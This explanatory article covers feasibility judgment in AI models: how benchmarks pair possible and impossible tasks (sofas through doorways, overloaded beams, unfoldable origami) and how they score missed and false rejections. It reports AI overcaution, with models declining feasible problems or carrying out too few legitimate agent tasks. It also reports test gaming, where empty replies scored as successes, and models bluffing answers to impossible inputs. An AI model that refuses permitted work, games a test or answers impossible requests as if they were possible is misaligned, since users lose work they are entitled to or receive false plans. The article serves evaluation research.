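# Can AI models reject physically impossible inputs? Feasibility judgments, abstention options and the two kinds of error

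## What does it mean for a model to reject a physically impossible input?

Feasibility judgment is the task of deciding whether a described object, scene or action can exist or happen. Engineers do this when they check whether a beam can carry a load. AI models now face the same task, because people ask them to complete designs, interpret pictures and plan errands for robots, and some of these inputs describe something impossible. A model can err in two ways, by answering an impossible request as if it were possible or by rejecting a request that is possible.

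Suppose a customer asks a model for a plan to move a sofa through a doorway 80 cm wide. The sofa is in a rigid crate 190 cm long, 95 cm deep and 85 cm high. No such plan exists, because the crate won't fit through however it is tilted or turned. Halperin, Sharir and Yehuda (2021) proved in *Throwing a Sofa Through the Window* that if a convex body (one without dents or hollows) can pass through a gap between two parallel edges by any motion, it can also slide straight through without rotating. Their proof follows the two planes that touch the body at the edges of the gap. These planes open one way as the body enters and the other way as it leaves, so at some instant they are parallel, and the body then lies between two parallel planes no further apart than the width of the gap. The crate is at least 85 cm thick in every direction, so it can't pass through an 80 cm gap of any height.

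Make the doorway 90 cm wide and a plan does exist: the movers tip the crate on to its back, so that the 85 cm side lies across the opening. The two requests form a twin pair, meaning a feasible item and an impossible item that differ in a single datum. (The crate matters. The theorem covers convex shapes only, and an unpacked sofa has an L-shaped profile that movers can sometimes hook round a door frame narrower than any of its outer measurements.)

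Three kinds of model come up in this field. A language model is a program trained on vast amounts of writing from the internet, news and books to predict the next piece of text, then trained further to follow instructions. A vision-language model also takes in images or video, usually through a small adapter that converts them into the format the language model uses internally for words. A reasoning model writes out intermediate working before its final answer, and some developers offer a model that can run with or without this step. The working matters here because it can mention a flaw in the input that the final reply leaves out.

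### Four situations that are easy to confuse

| Situation | With the sofa | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible: no valid state exists | An 85 cm crate and an 80 cm doorway | Reject, and name the measurement that rules the plan out |
| Improbable: odd but allowed | A 90 cm doorway, and movers on stilts | Answer as usual |
| Undeterminable: the evidence does not settle it | A photograph in which a coat stand hides half the doorway | Abstain, and say what is missing or ask for it |
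| Answerable, but the right choice is missing from the list | A 90 cm doorway, and the question "Which side goes across the opening, 95 cm or 190 cm?" | Choose "none of the above", or give the unlisted answer |

People have to learn to tell improbable events from impossible ones. In *Shades of Zero*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) wrote short event descriptions that start the same way and differ in the last few words, such as baking a cake inside an oven, an airfryer, a freezer or a sigh. Using an airfryer is unusual, while using a freezer would violate thermodynamics. They call the sigh version "inconceivable" because it has an abstract noun where the sentence needs a physical thing. Developmental studies they review found that preschool children tend to judge improbable events impossible, and get better at the distinction with age.

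Language models are prone to missing impossible inputs because their training rewards them for tracking which words tend to occur together, and an impossible sentence can be full of related words. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) compares a car that receives a parking ticket from the brake with one that receives it from the explorer. The first event is impossible, since a brake cannot write a ticket, even though brakes are closely associated with cars. An explorer has little to do with parking, but the second event is only unlikely because a person could write a ticket.

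In the undeterminable case, a definite outcome exists but the observer cannot work it out. *TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) produces such cases in simulated videos by hiding the decisive collision behind an opaque wall, or by stopping the video while dice are still tumbling and differences too small to see will determine how they land. The correct answer for both videos is "I cannot tell", because neither shows anything impossible. The paper separates these cases from ill-posed questions, such as one about a ball of a colour that never appears, where the question is faulty rather than the video.

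What the model should do next depends on whether more information would help. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a collection of questions that a model ought not to answer, separates questions that lack a key detail from those that have no agreed answer. The question about the sofa in the photograph lacks a detail, so it would be useful for the model to ask for the door's measurements. A prompt can also allow a response between answering and abstaining. *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues* (2026), a test of video models, prompts the model to answer if the evidence is sufficient, to offer a clearly marked guess if the evidence supports only a guess, and otherwise to state that the video does not settle the matter.

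A failed search can make an undeterminable case look impossible. If a planner tries a thousand manoeuvres without success, one that works may still exist. *SofaSpace* (Rong, Shi and Zheng, 2026), a benchmark about moving rigid bodies through tight spaces, therefore counts a search that ends without a result as "unknown", neither a success nor evidence of impossibility. The range of permitted moves also matters, as another result by Halperin and colleagues shows for a regular tetrahedron with edges of length 1 and a circular window. If the window's diameter is at least 1, the tetrahedron slides straight through. Between about 0.9014 and 1, it has to change direction but need not rotate. Between about 0.8956 and 0.9014, it has to rotate. Below about 0.8956, it cannot pass. Someone who tried only straight pushes would wrongly conclude that the tetrahedron cannot pass through any window with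 a diameter between about 0.8956 and 1.

When the correct answer is missing from a question's choices, the situation the question describes is still possible. In one example from *AQUA-Bench* (2026), a test for audio models, the model is given a recording of a barking dog and must identify the animal from the options cat, bird, lion, frog and "none of the above". In *Unsolvable Problem Detection*, Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024) include the removed answer among several defects in picture questions, along with answer lists unrelated to the question and questions that do not fit the image.

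Some tests don't distinguish between an impossible object and a correct answer missing from the choices. *GamiBench* (2025), an origami test, shows a crease pattern and four candidate origami models, and tells the AI to pick option E, "This fold is impossible", if none of the four is possible. Under that instruction, E would also be the right answer for a foldable pattern shown with four wrong candidates. An AI could therefore choose E by ruling out the four candidates, without judging whether the pattern can be folded.

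### Where impossibility comes from

An input is impossible only under stated assumptions about physics and geometry. The crate is assumed to be rigid, but a soft sofa might compress enough to fit. The judgment also depends on how precise the measurements are. If the crate measured 80.2 cm and the doorway "80 cm", a sensible mover would ask whether the doorway's width had been rounded.

An input is absolutely impossible if it breaks a physical law, as with the cake in the freezer or a plan that slides the sofa through the solid wall beside the door. The same is true of an input with contradictory geometry, but there the impossibility depends only on shape. Nobody can build a sofa with a rectangular seat whose opposite sides differ in length, whatever the material. The impossible crease patterns in *GamiBench* are also geometric contradictions, since they violate the constraints that any folded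 sheet has to satisfy.

Other requests describe an ordinary object and push it too far. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, use a steel beam whose load exceeds the load at which it collapses, and a turbine disk in a test above the speed at which it bursts. In the stated mechanical model no equilibrium exists beyond that point, so the stresses in the disk after such a test have no value, right or wrong. In a second paper, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, compute each limit by two independent methods. The result is a certified limit, a bound beyond which no valid state exists. It also allows a measure of how blatant a violation is. If *c* is the certified limit and *d* the stated load or speed, the margin is

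*m* = *d*/*c* − 1,

which is negative for a feasible item and positive for an impossible one. For the crate the limit on its smallest side is the 80 cm of the doorway, so an 85 cm side gives a margin of about +6%.

Two pieces of data can also conflict even when each would be plausible alone. In one problem from the first of these papers, a beam rests on a bed that can push up but not pull down. The loads imply that the beam's left end lifts by 3.49 mm, but the problem also gives a gauge reading of 2.84 mm downward, and no beam fits both. The equivalent for the sofa example would be a crate "85 cm high" that "slid under the 70 cm table this morning". A human or machine reader can easily drop one of the conflicting facts and solve what remains. That may be helpful, but it answers a different problem from the one posed.

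Finally, the scene may lack something. The doorway may be wide enough only with the door off its hinges, when nobody has a screwdriver, or the hall behind it may leave no room to turn. Such problems are specific to the scene and can often be fixed, so a good rejection should identify the problem rather than just say no. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) sorts infeasible requests about pictured scenes under nine labels: size, obstruction, tool absence, load, power, hazard, security, material and time. Hazard and security don't fit well in that list, since a dangerous action is often possible. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026), a decision method for robots that take spoken or written orders, separates infeasible instructions (the robot lacks an object, a location or a capability) from unsafe ones (a safety rule forbids the action, or the speaker has no authority to order it). The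 robot should refuse both, but only infeasible instructions test its judgment about what can happen.

### The two errors and who pays for them

A *rejection* is any response that declines an item as impossible or as having no valid answer. A *missed rejection* is accepting or answering an impossible item, and a *false rejection* is declining a feasible one. Other papers describe these errors differently. Yang and Wang use the terms misses and false alarms, while Rong and colleagues count the invalid motions that a model's reconstruction of a scene allows and the valid motions that it rules out.

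*Abstention* is broader than rejection. The survey *Know Your Limits* (2024) defines it as the refusal to answer a query, including refusals due to uncertainty or to avoid harm. "I don't know how wide the door is" is an abstention, but it doesn't claim that the move is impossible. In practice, researchers often count the two together. Yang and Wang score a reply as a rejection if its status is "cannot solve" or if it omits a required answer, so a reply that cites tedious arithmetic as the reason for stopping scores the same as one that identifies the flaw. They examine the stated reasons separately.

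In the sofa example, a missed rejection means the movers take the crate to an 80 cm doorway it can't fit through. The customer pays for a failed delivery and the movers lose an afternoon, but everyone finds out about the mistake. A false rejection of the 90 cm doorway is an easy mistake to make, by comparing the crate's 95 cm depth with the opening without considering that the crate could be tipped. The customer then gives up a sofa that would have fitted or pays to have it hoisted through the window, and the shop may lose a sale. Probably nobody learns of this mistake, because nobody carries the crate to the door. User complaints will therefore tend to reveal missed rejections but not false ones.

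There is no neutral way to weigh the two errors against each other. Derner has the robot's operator do it with a table of losses, which expresses a preference and does not estimate real damage. In the main version, carrying out an infeasible instruction has a loss of 3, refusing a clear one has a loss of 4, and asking a question has a loss of 1 in either case. If an instruction can only be clear or infeasible, the best action depends on the probability *p* that it is clear. The expected loss is 3(1 − *p*) for acting, 4*p* for refusing and 1 for asking, so the robot should act when *p* is above 2/3, refuse when it is below 1/4, and ask in between. If the sofa instruction has an even chance of being feasible, the robot should ask. If asking has a loss of 2, as in one of the alternative tables, it never has the lowest expected loss when these are the only two possibilities, and the robot should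 act when *p* is above 3/7 and refuse when it is below. Carrying out an unsafe instruction has a loss of 20, so the threshold for acting is much higher when the instruction might be unsafe.

### Ways to put the question

The most direct format is the *feasibility-only question*, a yes/no question such as "Can this crate pass through this doorway?" Yan and colleagues pose each of their flawed requests both in free form and as a yes/no question that points at the flaw, for instance by asking whether the scene's layout, physics and tools allow the task. The yes/no version is easy to score, but it gives the model a hint that it wouldn't get from a customer asking for a moving plan.

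Multiple-choice tests need a way for the model to reject every option, and test designers provide it differently. Miyai and colleagues compare a plain list of options, a list with a *none-of-the-above option*, and a list with an added instruction to choose that answer if all the others are wrong. With the plain list, they count a reply as correct if it states that no option fits, declines to answer, or gives something close to the answer they had removed. In *VisionTrap*, Saadat, Aziz and colleagues (2025) show images of things that cannot exist, list four invalid choices, and let the model return the number 5 for "uncertain". Because 5 covers both "it is impossible to answer" and "it is not known", it shows that the model abstained but not which of the two applies.

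A *full-answer request* asks the model to solve a problem and also lets it reject the problem, though rejection is not the main task. The engineering problems of Yang and Wang take this form. The model returns its numbers in a structured reply with a status field that reads "solved" or "cannot solve", and downstream software may read only that field. A reply that mentions the flaw in its prose but still returns numbers marked "solved" therefore counts as a missed rejection. A single status for the whole reply can also be too coarse. In the beam problems of the second paper, three of the four requested quantities do not depend on the stated load and keep their values even when that load would make the beam collapse. The fourth, the bending moment left in the beam after unloading, has no value in that case. Yang and Wang therefore also try a version with a separate status for each answer.

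Free-text replies are closest to ordinary use but the hardest to score, because a reply can change position partway through. *More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026), a study of unsolvable mathematics problems, counts a reply as "unsolvable" only if it reaches that conclusion and does not later go back to solving. If a model says that a crate is 5 cm too wide for a doorway but then advises the movers to tilt it and push gently, the reply would count as accepting the job under this rule.

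## How can a test separate real detection from a habit of saying "impossible"?

A program can do well on impossible requests without reading them. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) showed this with the airline part of τ-bench, a test in which AI agents (models that act through software tools) handle customers' requests. Some of the requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the test counted an empty reply to these as a success. An agent that always returned nothing therefore succeeded on 38% of the tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o.

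Real models can get credit in much the same way. In the first of Yang and Wang's two studies, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b rejected 10 of 30 impossible mechanics problems. This doesn't show even a modest ability to spot them, because the model also rejected 14 of the 30 feasible versions, each time citing only the difficulty of computing by hand.

### Building an impossible twin

Most test designers start from a feasible item with a known answer and change one thing. For their first study, Yang and Wang drew dimensions and loads at random and kept a problem only if two independently programmed solvers agreed on every numerical answer to one part in a million. They also discarded problems that could be read in a second way that gave a noticeably different answer. Then they changed one value or premise, such as the load on a beam. Since the rest of the text stays the same, a consistent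 difference between a model's responses to the two versions must come from that change.

The method also works outside mechanics. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs of office and travel tasks for agents in simulated software environments. The two versions in each pair differ in the instruction, the data or the available tools, and the agent should carry out the first and decline or query the second. Many of the second versions are ambiguous or risky, so the test covers abstention in general. Automatically replaying the required tool calls shows that the first version can succeed. No such demonstration exists for the second version, so a language model looks for counterexamples to the claim that the agent should abstain. Three people independently checked 100 of the pairs and rated 94, 96 and 98 of them as well designed, which is good but leaves a few doubtful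 labels.

A theorem can prove that a beam cannot carry a given load. In their second study, Yang and Wang calculate upper and lower bounds on the load at which a steel beam collapses. Any pattern of hinges that would let the beam fold gives a load at or above the true collapse load. Any set of internal forces that balances the load without exceeding the steel's strength gives a load at or below it. When the lowest upper bound equals the highest lower bound, that value is the exact limit, and the beam cannot carry more. Across 132 beam designs, the two bounds agreed to within four parts in a million billion.

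Like the planner's thousand failed manoeuvres, a numerical search that finds no valid state does not prove that none exists. For a spinning disk, Yang and Wang therefore require both that the two solvers find no valid state and that the stated speed exceed a burst speed derived from the balance of forces. A crashed simulation is not proof either, since it may only have been set up badly. In the first study, the structural simulation program OpenSees therefore had to show the failure itself, such as the beam collapsing early or its end lifting off the bed.

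Failure by every AI system tried so far is even weaker evidence that a task is impossible. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) audits a collection of computer tasks for agents, 125 of which had no honest pass. Some such tasks are broken, but others may need an ability that current agents lack. The archive includes runs with an empty solution, a control that takes little effort and would have exposed the flaw in τ-bench.

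Removing the right answer from a multiple-choice list doesn't always create an item with no valid answer, because an equivalent form may remain, such as "1/2" after "0.5" is deleted. In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) filtered out items where a remaining option might still be valid, which reduced a set of 400 questions from many subjects to 340.

### Rounding and unstated assumptions

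Mechanics has cases like the 80.2 cm crate and the "80 cm" doorway. Suppose a beam's collapse factor (the multiple of its reference load at which it collapses) is 1.701, but the problem gives 1.706, about 0.3% too high. The collapse load is proportional to the strength of the steel, so if the problem gives that strength as 235 units and the true value is 235.5, the limit rises by 0.2%. Rounding in the other inputs could easily account for the rest.

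Yang and Wang checked whether rounding could make the impossible cases feasible by moving every printed input to the ends of its rounding interval. Every beam in their main set overloaded by 3% or less became feasible somewhere within the rounding, as did every disk 1% or less over its burst speed. Beams overloaded by 10% or more and disks 3% or more over their burst speed stayed impossible at every combination of endpoints they tried. This doesn't quite prove that they are impossible for the values in between, because Yang and Wang did not show that the limit only rises or only falls as each input increases. A model that accepts a beam 0.3% over its limit may be treating the data as approximate, as an engineer often would. Unless the text says the data are exact, only the larger violations are a fair test of detection.

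An unstated assumption can matter more than rounding. Where two beam sections of different strength meet over a support, standard theory uses the weaker one, but the original problems did not say so. If the stronger section is used instead, 14 of the 20 impossible beams in the main set become feasible. Both solvers used the weaker section, so comparing their results, which helps catch calculation errors, could not reveal the omission. A second reader is needed to check the problems for ambiguous wording.

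### Checking for giveaways

A model might also separate impossible items from feasible ones by a surface feature that correlates with the label. Changing one datum can easily create such a feature, because a load raised above the collapse load tends to be large. Yang and Wang measured this problem with the *AUC* (area under the curve), which here is the chance that a randomly chosen impossible item has a higher stated load or speed than a randomly chosen feasible one. An AUC of 0.5 means that the number doesn't help predict the label. For the 30 pairs in their first study, the AUC of the changed datum was between 0.94 and 1.00, so a rule based on this number alone could have sorted the items almost perfectly.

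That result means the scores alone cannot rule out a shortcut, but it does not invalidate the first study. The models saw one problem at a time and had no labels from which to learn a cut-off. Also, 275 of the 279 rejections by the 13 models other than gpt-oss-120b named the planted flaw, and a model relying on a vague sense that the number was large would not reliably do that.

The second study drew the stated loads for both groups from the same distribution and designed each beam so that its limit fell on the required side. The AUC dropped to between 0.48 and 0.57. Training two kinds of statistical classifier on all the printed inputs revealed no consistent cue, though a weak one could have gone undetected with so few items. This fix made the feasible and impossible items separate designs, so nobody can compare a model's responses to the same beam before and after a single change.

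### Scoring both errors

Each reply falls into one of four cells.

| | Model rejects | Model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible item | Hit (share *H*) | Missed rejection (share 1 − *H*) |
| Feasible item | False rejection (share *F*) | Acceptance (share 1 − *F*) |

*H* is the rejection rate on impossible items and *F* the rejection rate on feasible ones. (Signal-detection papers often use "correct rejection" for the bottom right cell, meaning that the observer rightly reported no signal. In a test about rejecting problems the phrase is a trap.)

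Accuracy alone can hide the difference between detecting impossible inputs and rejecting most inputs out of habit. In a hypothetical test with 80 impossible and 20 feasible items, Model A rejects 56 of the impossible items and 2 of the feasible ones. Model B rejects 90% of items regardless of their content, including 72 impossible items and 18 feasible ones. Both models are 74% accurate.

| | Model A | Model B |
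|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (56 + 18)/100 = 74% | (72 + 2)/100 = 74% |
| *H* | 70% | 90% |
| *F* | 10% | 90% |
| *H* − *F* | 60 points | 0 |
| *d′* | 1.81 | 0 |
| *c* | 0.38 | −1.28 |

Model B has the higher rejection rate on impossible items, even though it detects nothing, so that rate alone is misleading. The simplest remedy is to subtract *F* from *H*. The difference, which statisticians call Youden's *J* and use for medical tests, is zero for any model that ignores the content of the item. Using equal numbers of feasible and impossible items also helps, because accuracy then equals (1 + *H* − *F*)/2. On such a test, model A would score 80% and model B 50%.

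The last two rows of the table come from signal detection theory, which treats a judgment as a threshold on a scale of evidence. Imagine that every item produces some amount of evidence of impossibility inside the model. Impossible items produce more on average, but the two distributions overlap, and the model rejects whenever the evidence passes its threshold. Sensitivity, written *d′* ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two distributions in units of their spread. The criterion, written *c* by convention, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them, and it measures response bias. (It is unrelated to a certified limit, also written *c*.) *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to language models, gives the usual formulas:

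*d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

*c* = −½[z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations from the mean of a bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A positive *c* means a bias against rejecting inputs, and a negative *c* means a bias toward rejecting them.

*d′* is worth computing because *H* − *F* changes with the threshold even when the model's ability to separate impossible items from feasible ones stays the same. With *d′* at 1.8 and a neutral criterion, a model would reject about 82% of impossible items and 18% of feasible ones, a difference of 63 points. If the criterion moves to 1.5 while *d′* stays at 1.8, the rates become 27% and 1%, and the difference falls to 27 points.

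In *AgentAbstain*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 had almost the same sensitivity, 1.78 and 1.73, but criteria of 0.47 and 0.01. These values imply that GPT-5.5 declined about 66% of the tasks it should have declined and 9% of those it should have carried out, while Opus 4.7 declined about 80% and 19%. Most of the difference is in willingness to decline, which makes Opus 4.7 look more careful on the first rate and more obstructive on the second.

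Prompts can also make a model seem better at detection than it is. Liu and colleagues added a strict instruction to verify each request before acting and to refuse or ask if any check failed. Opus 4.7's success on tasks it should decline rose from 79.0% to 92.9%, but it also abstained on 40.7% of the tasks it should have carried out, up from 18.8%, and *d′* hardly changed (1.73 to 1.77). The same instruction raised Gemini 3 Flash's *d′* from 1.49 to 1.90, so a prompt can sometimes improve discrimination as well as shift the threshold. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) found a larger effect on bias than on discriminability in a related setting, refusals of unsafe requests.

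A model that never rejects anything has an *F* of 0, so it would look flawless if only false rejections were counted. On the beams in Yang and Wang's second study, Claude Opus 4.8 rejected none of the 20 feasible ones and none of the 20 impossible ones. The formulas for *d′* and *c* don't work with these rates because z(0) is minus infinity. A common correction, used in the study of system prompts, adds 0.5 to each count of rejections and 1 to each total. Both rates then become 0.5/21, or 2.4%, which gives a *d′* of 0 (no detection) and a *c* of 1.98 (a strong tendency to accept).

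With this repair, a perfect model gets a *d′* of 3.96 on 20 items of each kind and 4.28 on 30, so perfect scores from tests of different sizes can't be compared directly. When the groups are unequal in size, the repair can also give a positive *d′* to a model that doesn't distinguish between them. A model that rejected every item in the invented test above, with its 80 impossible and 20 feasible items, would get a *d′* of about 0.5.

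The formulas assume bell-shaped distributions with equal spread, and a single pair of rates isn't enough to test that assumption. One check is to change something that should affect only the threshold. In a study of whether models can tell AI-written texts from human ones, *Represented but misread* (2026) swaps the order of the answer options and tells the model that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts come from an AI. If the theory fits, these changes shift *c* but not *d′*. Even then, *d′* shows only that the responses separate the two groups, which could happen because the model understands mechanics or because it picks up on a giveaway in the numbers.

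### The strict pair score

When items come in twin pairs, a simpler score that doesn't assume bell curves is the share of pairs in which the model gets both versions right. A model that always answers or always rejects scores 0. A model that rejects at random with probability *r* gets both right with probability *r*(1 − *r*), which is never more than 25%. The best of the 17 models in *AgentAbstain*, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 59.5%. The strict instruction that seemed to make Opus 4.7 more careful lowered its pair score from 59.1% to 51.2%.

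A pair score mixes detection with problem-solving if the feasible version also needs a correct solution, because a model can fail the pair through bad arithmetic. One remedy is to count only pairs whose feasible version the model has solved. Kim and Jung do this strictly, counting a question only if the model answered the original correctly in every repeated run. When they removed the right option, GPT-4.1-nano, the smallest commercial model they tested, picked an invalid one in 52.2% of its replies overall and in 45.5% on questions it had reliably solved. Not knowing the answer explains only a small part of that failure. The subset of solved questions differs from model to model, so these rates are a poor basis for ranking models.

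### When declining pays

A scoring rule sets a threshold for answering, much as Derner's table of losses does for a robot. Suppose that a right answer earns *a* points, a wrong one costs *b*, and declining earns 0. If the model's answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected score for answering is

*ap* − *b*(1 − *p*),

which is above zero only when

*p* > *b*/(*a* + *b*).

With +1 for a right answer and −9 for a wrong one, the threshold is 9/10, so the model should answer only when it is more than 90% confident. With +4 and −1 the threshold is 1/5. If wrong answers cost nothing, the threshold is zero and a guess never does worse than declining, which is how most tests of language models work. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that this kind of grading rewards bluffing, and proposes that each question state a confidence target *t* together with a penalty of *t*/(1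 − *t*). (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for a target of 75%. Its own formula gives 3, and a penalty of 2 corresponds to a target of two thirds.)

Engineers have known this principle as Chow's rule since 1970. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) states it for a classifier that loses 1 for an error and a smaller amount *r* for declining. The classifier should decline when its most likely answer has a probability of 1 − *r* or less. This is the same threshold as *b*/(*a* + *b*), because compared with declining, a right answer saves *a* = *r* and a wrong one loses a further *b* = 1 − *r*.

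The points stated in the prompt strongly affect when a model should decline a problem that may be impossible. Take a model that solves 95% of feasible problems. Under the +1/−9 rule, it should decline when its estimated probability that the problem is impossible exceeds about 5%. Under +4/−1, it should answer until that probability passes 79%. Two models with identical sensitivity that follow their scoring rules sensibly could therefore have very different rejection rates because their prompts stated different points.

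This may explain why changing the penalty in Kim and Jung's experiments hardly changed the share of invalid choices for most models. They gave +4 for a right answer and tried penalties of 0.5, 1 and 2, which correspond to thresholds of 11%, 20% and 33%. Even at the highest of these, a model needs only modest confidence to answer. A penalty of 36 would have raised the threshold to 90% and might have had more effect. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) also uses a mild penalty in one prompt, which deducts 1/(*N* − 1) points for a wrong choice among *N* options, as some school exams do. The threshold is then 1/*N*, so a model should decline only if it has no idea which option is best.

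The rule specifies how a model should act on its confidence but doesn't make that confidence accurate. It also gives a model zero both for recognising an impossible problem and for giving up on a feasible one, so a total score under such a rule cannot replace *H* and *F*.

### What a rejection is worth when impossible inputs are rare

Tests often contain as many impossible items as feasible ones, but ordinary use probably doesn't. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 requests are impossible, and that a model has an *H* of 95% and an *F* of 5%. It rejects 95 of the 100 impossible requests and 495 of the 9,900 feasible ones, so only 95 of its 590 rejections, or about 16%, are right. On a test with equal numbers of both kinds, 95% of the same model's rejections would be right.

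In general, if a share *π* of inputs is impossible, the share of rejections that are right is

*πH* / (*πH* + (1 − *π*)*F*).

Improving *H* barely helps when *π* is small. Raising *H* to 100% increases the figure in the example only to 17%, while cutting *F* from 5% to 1% instead increases it to 49%. For a company that screens mostly sound designs, the false rejection rate determines whether engineers keep reading the warnings.

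### How much 20 or 30 items can show

The trouble is that small tests say little about small rates. The Wilson interval, a standard formula, gives the range of true rates reasonably compatible with an observed proportion. At the usual 95% level it gives these ranges:

| Share of items rejected | 20 items | 30 items |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0–16% | 0–11% |
| Half | 30–70% | 33–67% |
| All | 84–100% | 89–100% |

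A model that falsely rejects none of 30 feasible items could still have a true *F* of 11%. At that rate, if 1% of inputs were impossible and *H* were 95%, more than nine in ten of its rejections would be wrong. Lowering the upper end of the interval to 1% would take about 380 feasible items with no false rejections.

Comparing two models or two prompts is more efficient if both are tested on the same items, because only the items on which their results differ help tell them apart. Suppose a model rejects none of 20 impossible items with the old prompt and 5 with a new one. If the new prompt had no effect, each of the five changes would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of all five going the same way would be 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%. That just misses the usual 5% standard, which six changes in the same direction would meet.

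These intervals account for the chance selection of test items, but scores can also vary between runs on the same items. Claude Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the 30 impossible problems in three runs of Yang and Wang's first study. In a new collection begun about a day after the first, with the same prompts and the same reported model name, it rejected only 12. That is 40%, well below the interval of 59% to 88% around the first score. The developer may have changed something without changing the model's name, or the model's answers may vary this much between runs. Overall scores varied less in repeated runs of *AgentAbstain*. GPT-5.5's pair score stayed between 52.6% and 55.1% across three runs, although its result changed at least once on 16% of the tasks it should have declined.

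### Calls that return no answer

Some calls end with no usable reply because the model runs out of time or the software around it fails. How the tester scores these calls can affect the result more than anything else. Gemini 4 Argon rejected 3 of the 20 impossible beams in Yang and Wang's second study, accepted 2 and returned nothing for 15, mostly because it hit the 45-minute time limit. Its rejection rate is 15% if missing replies count as misses, 60% if they are excluded, and 90% if they count as rejections.

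Yang and Wang count silence as a miss, which seems right, since a user who gets no answer has not been warned about the beam. It is also safer, because a model that keeps searching for a nonexistent solution may time out more often on impossible items without reporting that they are impossible. Gemini 4 Argon returned nothing for only 4 of the 20 feasible beams, so counting silence as rejection would give it an *H* of 90% and an *F* of 20%, which looks like respectable detection. On feasible items, Yang and Wang record silence as a failure to solve and leave it out of *F*, so a model can have a low *F* even when many of its calls return nothing. The number of silent calls therefore needs its own column.

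An agent can also stop before doing any harm but never say why. Liu and colleagues treat this as a failure because it gives the user nothing to act on. Giving full credit for these silent stops would raise the pair score of the model Kimi K2.5 from 33.5% to 57.6%.

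## Can vision models tell a foldable paper pattern from an impossible one?

Origami is a good test of feasibility judgment because a computer program can check whether each pattern is correctly labeled as foldable or impossible. A crease pattern is a drawing of the unfolded sheet, with a line for every fold in the finished model. A mountain fold leaves a ridge facing the viewer, and a valley fold leaves a trough. *GamiBench*, discussed earlier for its option E ("This fold is impossible"), is the most direct test of whether AI models reject unfoldable patterns. It has 186 crease patterns that fold and 186 that don't, and its December 2025 paper reports scores for 21 models. The most accurate model, GPT-5, found the right shape for 64.0% of the foldable patterns but rejected only 8.4% of the impossible ones.

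That may be a failure to notice impossible inputs. But the paper also lists 19 of the 21 models as rejecting foldable patterns more often than impossible ones. A model that ignored the pattern would do better, because it would reject both kinds at about the same rate. Either the models process origami patterns in some unexpected way, or the paper contains a reporting error.

### When a pattern folds flat

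Most of the rules come from two theorems about interior vertices, which are points inside the sheet where creases meet. Both theorems assume that every crease is folded and that the result lies flat.

Maekawa's theorem is about the number of creases. If *M* mountain folds and *V* valley folds meet at the vertex, then *M* and *V* differ by exactly two. To see why, imagine cutting out a small disc around the vertex and folding it flat. Seen edge-on, the rim of the disc is a closed loop that doubles back at every crease, turning 180° one way at a mountain and 180° the other way at a valley. A closed loop that doesn't cross itself turns through 360° in total, so

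180(*M* − *V*) = ±360, and *M* − *V* = ±2.

Kawasaki's theorem requires every other angle between the creases around the vertex to add up to 180°. Each fold turns the paper over, so successive angles run in opposite directions, and they must cancel out for the last panel to end where the first one began.

A crease pattern can satisfy both Kawasaki's theorem and Maekawa's theorem and still be impossible to fold flat. For example, suppose four creases meet at a vertex, with angles of 90°, 45°, 90° and 135° between them. The alternate angles add up to 90 + 90 = 180 and 45 + 135 = 180, so the vertex satisfies Kawasaki's theorem. Maekawa's theorem requires three of the creases to be of one kind, mountain or valley, and one of the other. The 45° panel is narrower than both its neighbours, so if its two creases were the same kind, both neighbours would fold over the same face of it and collide.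 The odd crease therefore has to be one of the two beside the 45° panel, and a drawing that puts it elsewhere can't fold flat.

If the last two angles are 100° and 125° instead, the alternate sums become 190° and 170°, and following the paper round gives 90 − 45 + 100 − 125 = 20. The last edge misses the first by 20°, and no choice of mountain and valley folds will close the gap.

A whole sheet can fail to fold flat even when every vertex passes, because its layers can block each other. *Finding Some Impossibility of Flat-Folding of Given Origami Crease Pattern* (Nakajima, 2025) works through a known example with six panels. Two panels joined by a crease must lie on the same side of any third panel that covers the crease. Suppose panel 3 lies above panel 1. Panel 1 covers the crease between 3 and 4 and the crease between 4 and 5, so 4 and 5 are also above 1. Panel 5 covers the crease between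 1 and 2, so 2 is below 5. Panel 2 covers the crease between 5 and 6 and the crease between 6 and 1, so 6 and 1 are above 2. But panel 1 covers the crease between 2 and 3, so 3 must be below 1, which contradicts the assumption. Starting with 3 below 1 leads to the same contradiction with above and below swapped.

Deciding whether a pattern folds flat is NP-hard, and no known fast method works for every pattern. Such a method would also solve a large family of other problems that most computer scientists believe have no fast solution. (Bern and Hayes published the original proof, and a later team corrected it.) *Computing Flat-Folded States*, by Akitaya, Demaine and Ku, describes a method that splits the undecided layer orders into groups that don't affect one another and searches each group separately. The work grows exponentially only with the size of a group, so many practical patterns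 are easier to settle because their groups are small. Ku's program Flat-Folder comes with a collection of foldable designs, which is where GamiBench got its 186 foldable patterns.

Impossible patterns are much easier to make than foldable ones. In *Can AI Understand the Language of Origami?*, Agarwal, Wu and colleagues (2026) generated 50,000 random lists of up to eight fold lines. When their software made the folds one after another, 18.6% of the lists with eight folds worked. When it drew the same lines all at once on an unfolded sheet, almost none of the patterns from those eight-fold lists could fold flat.

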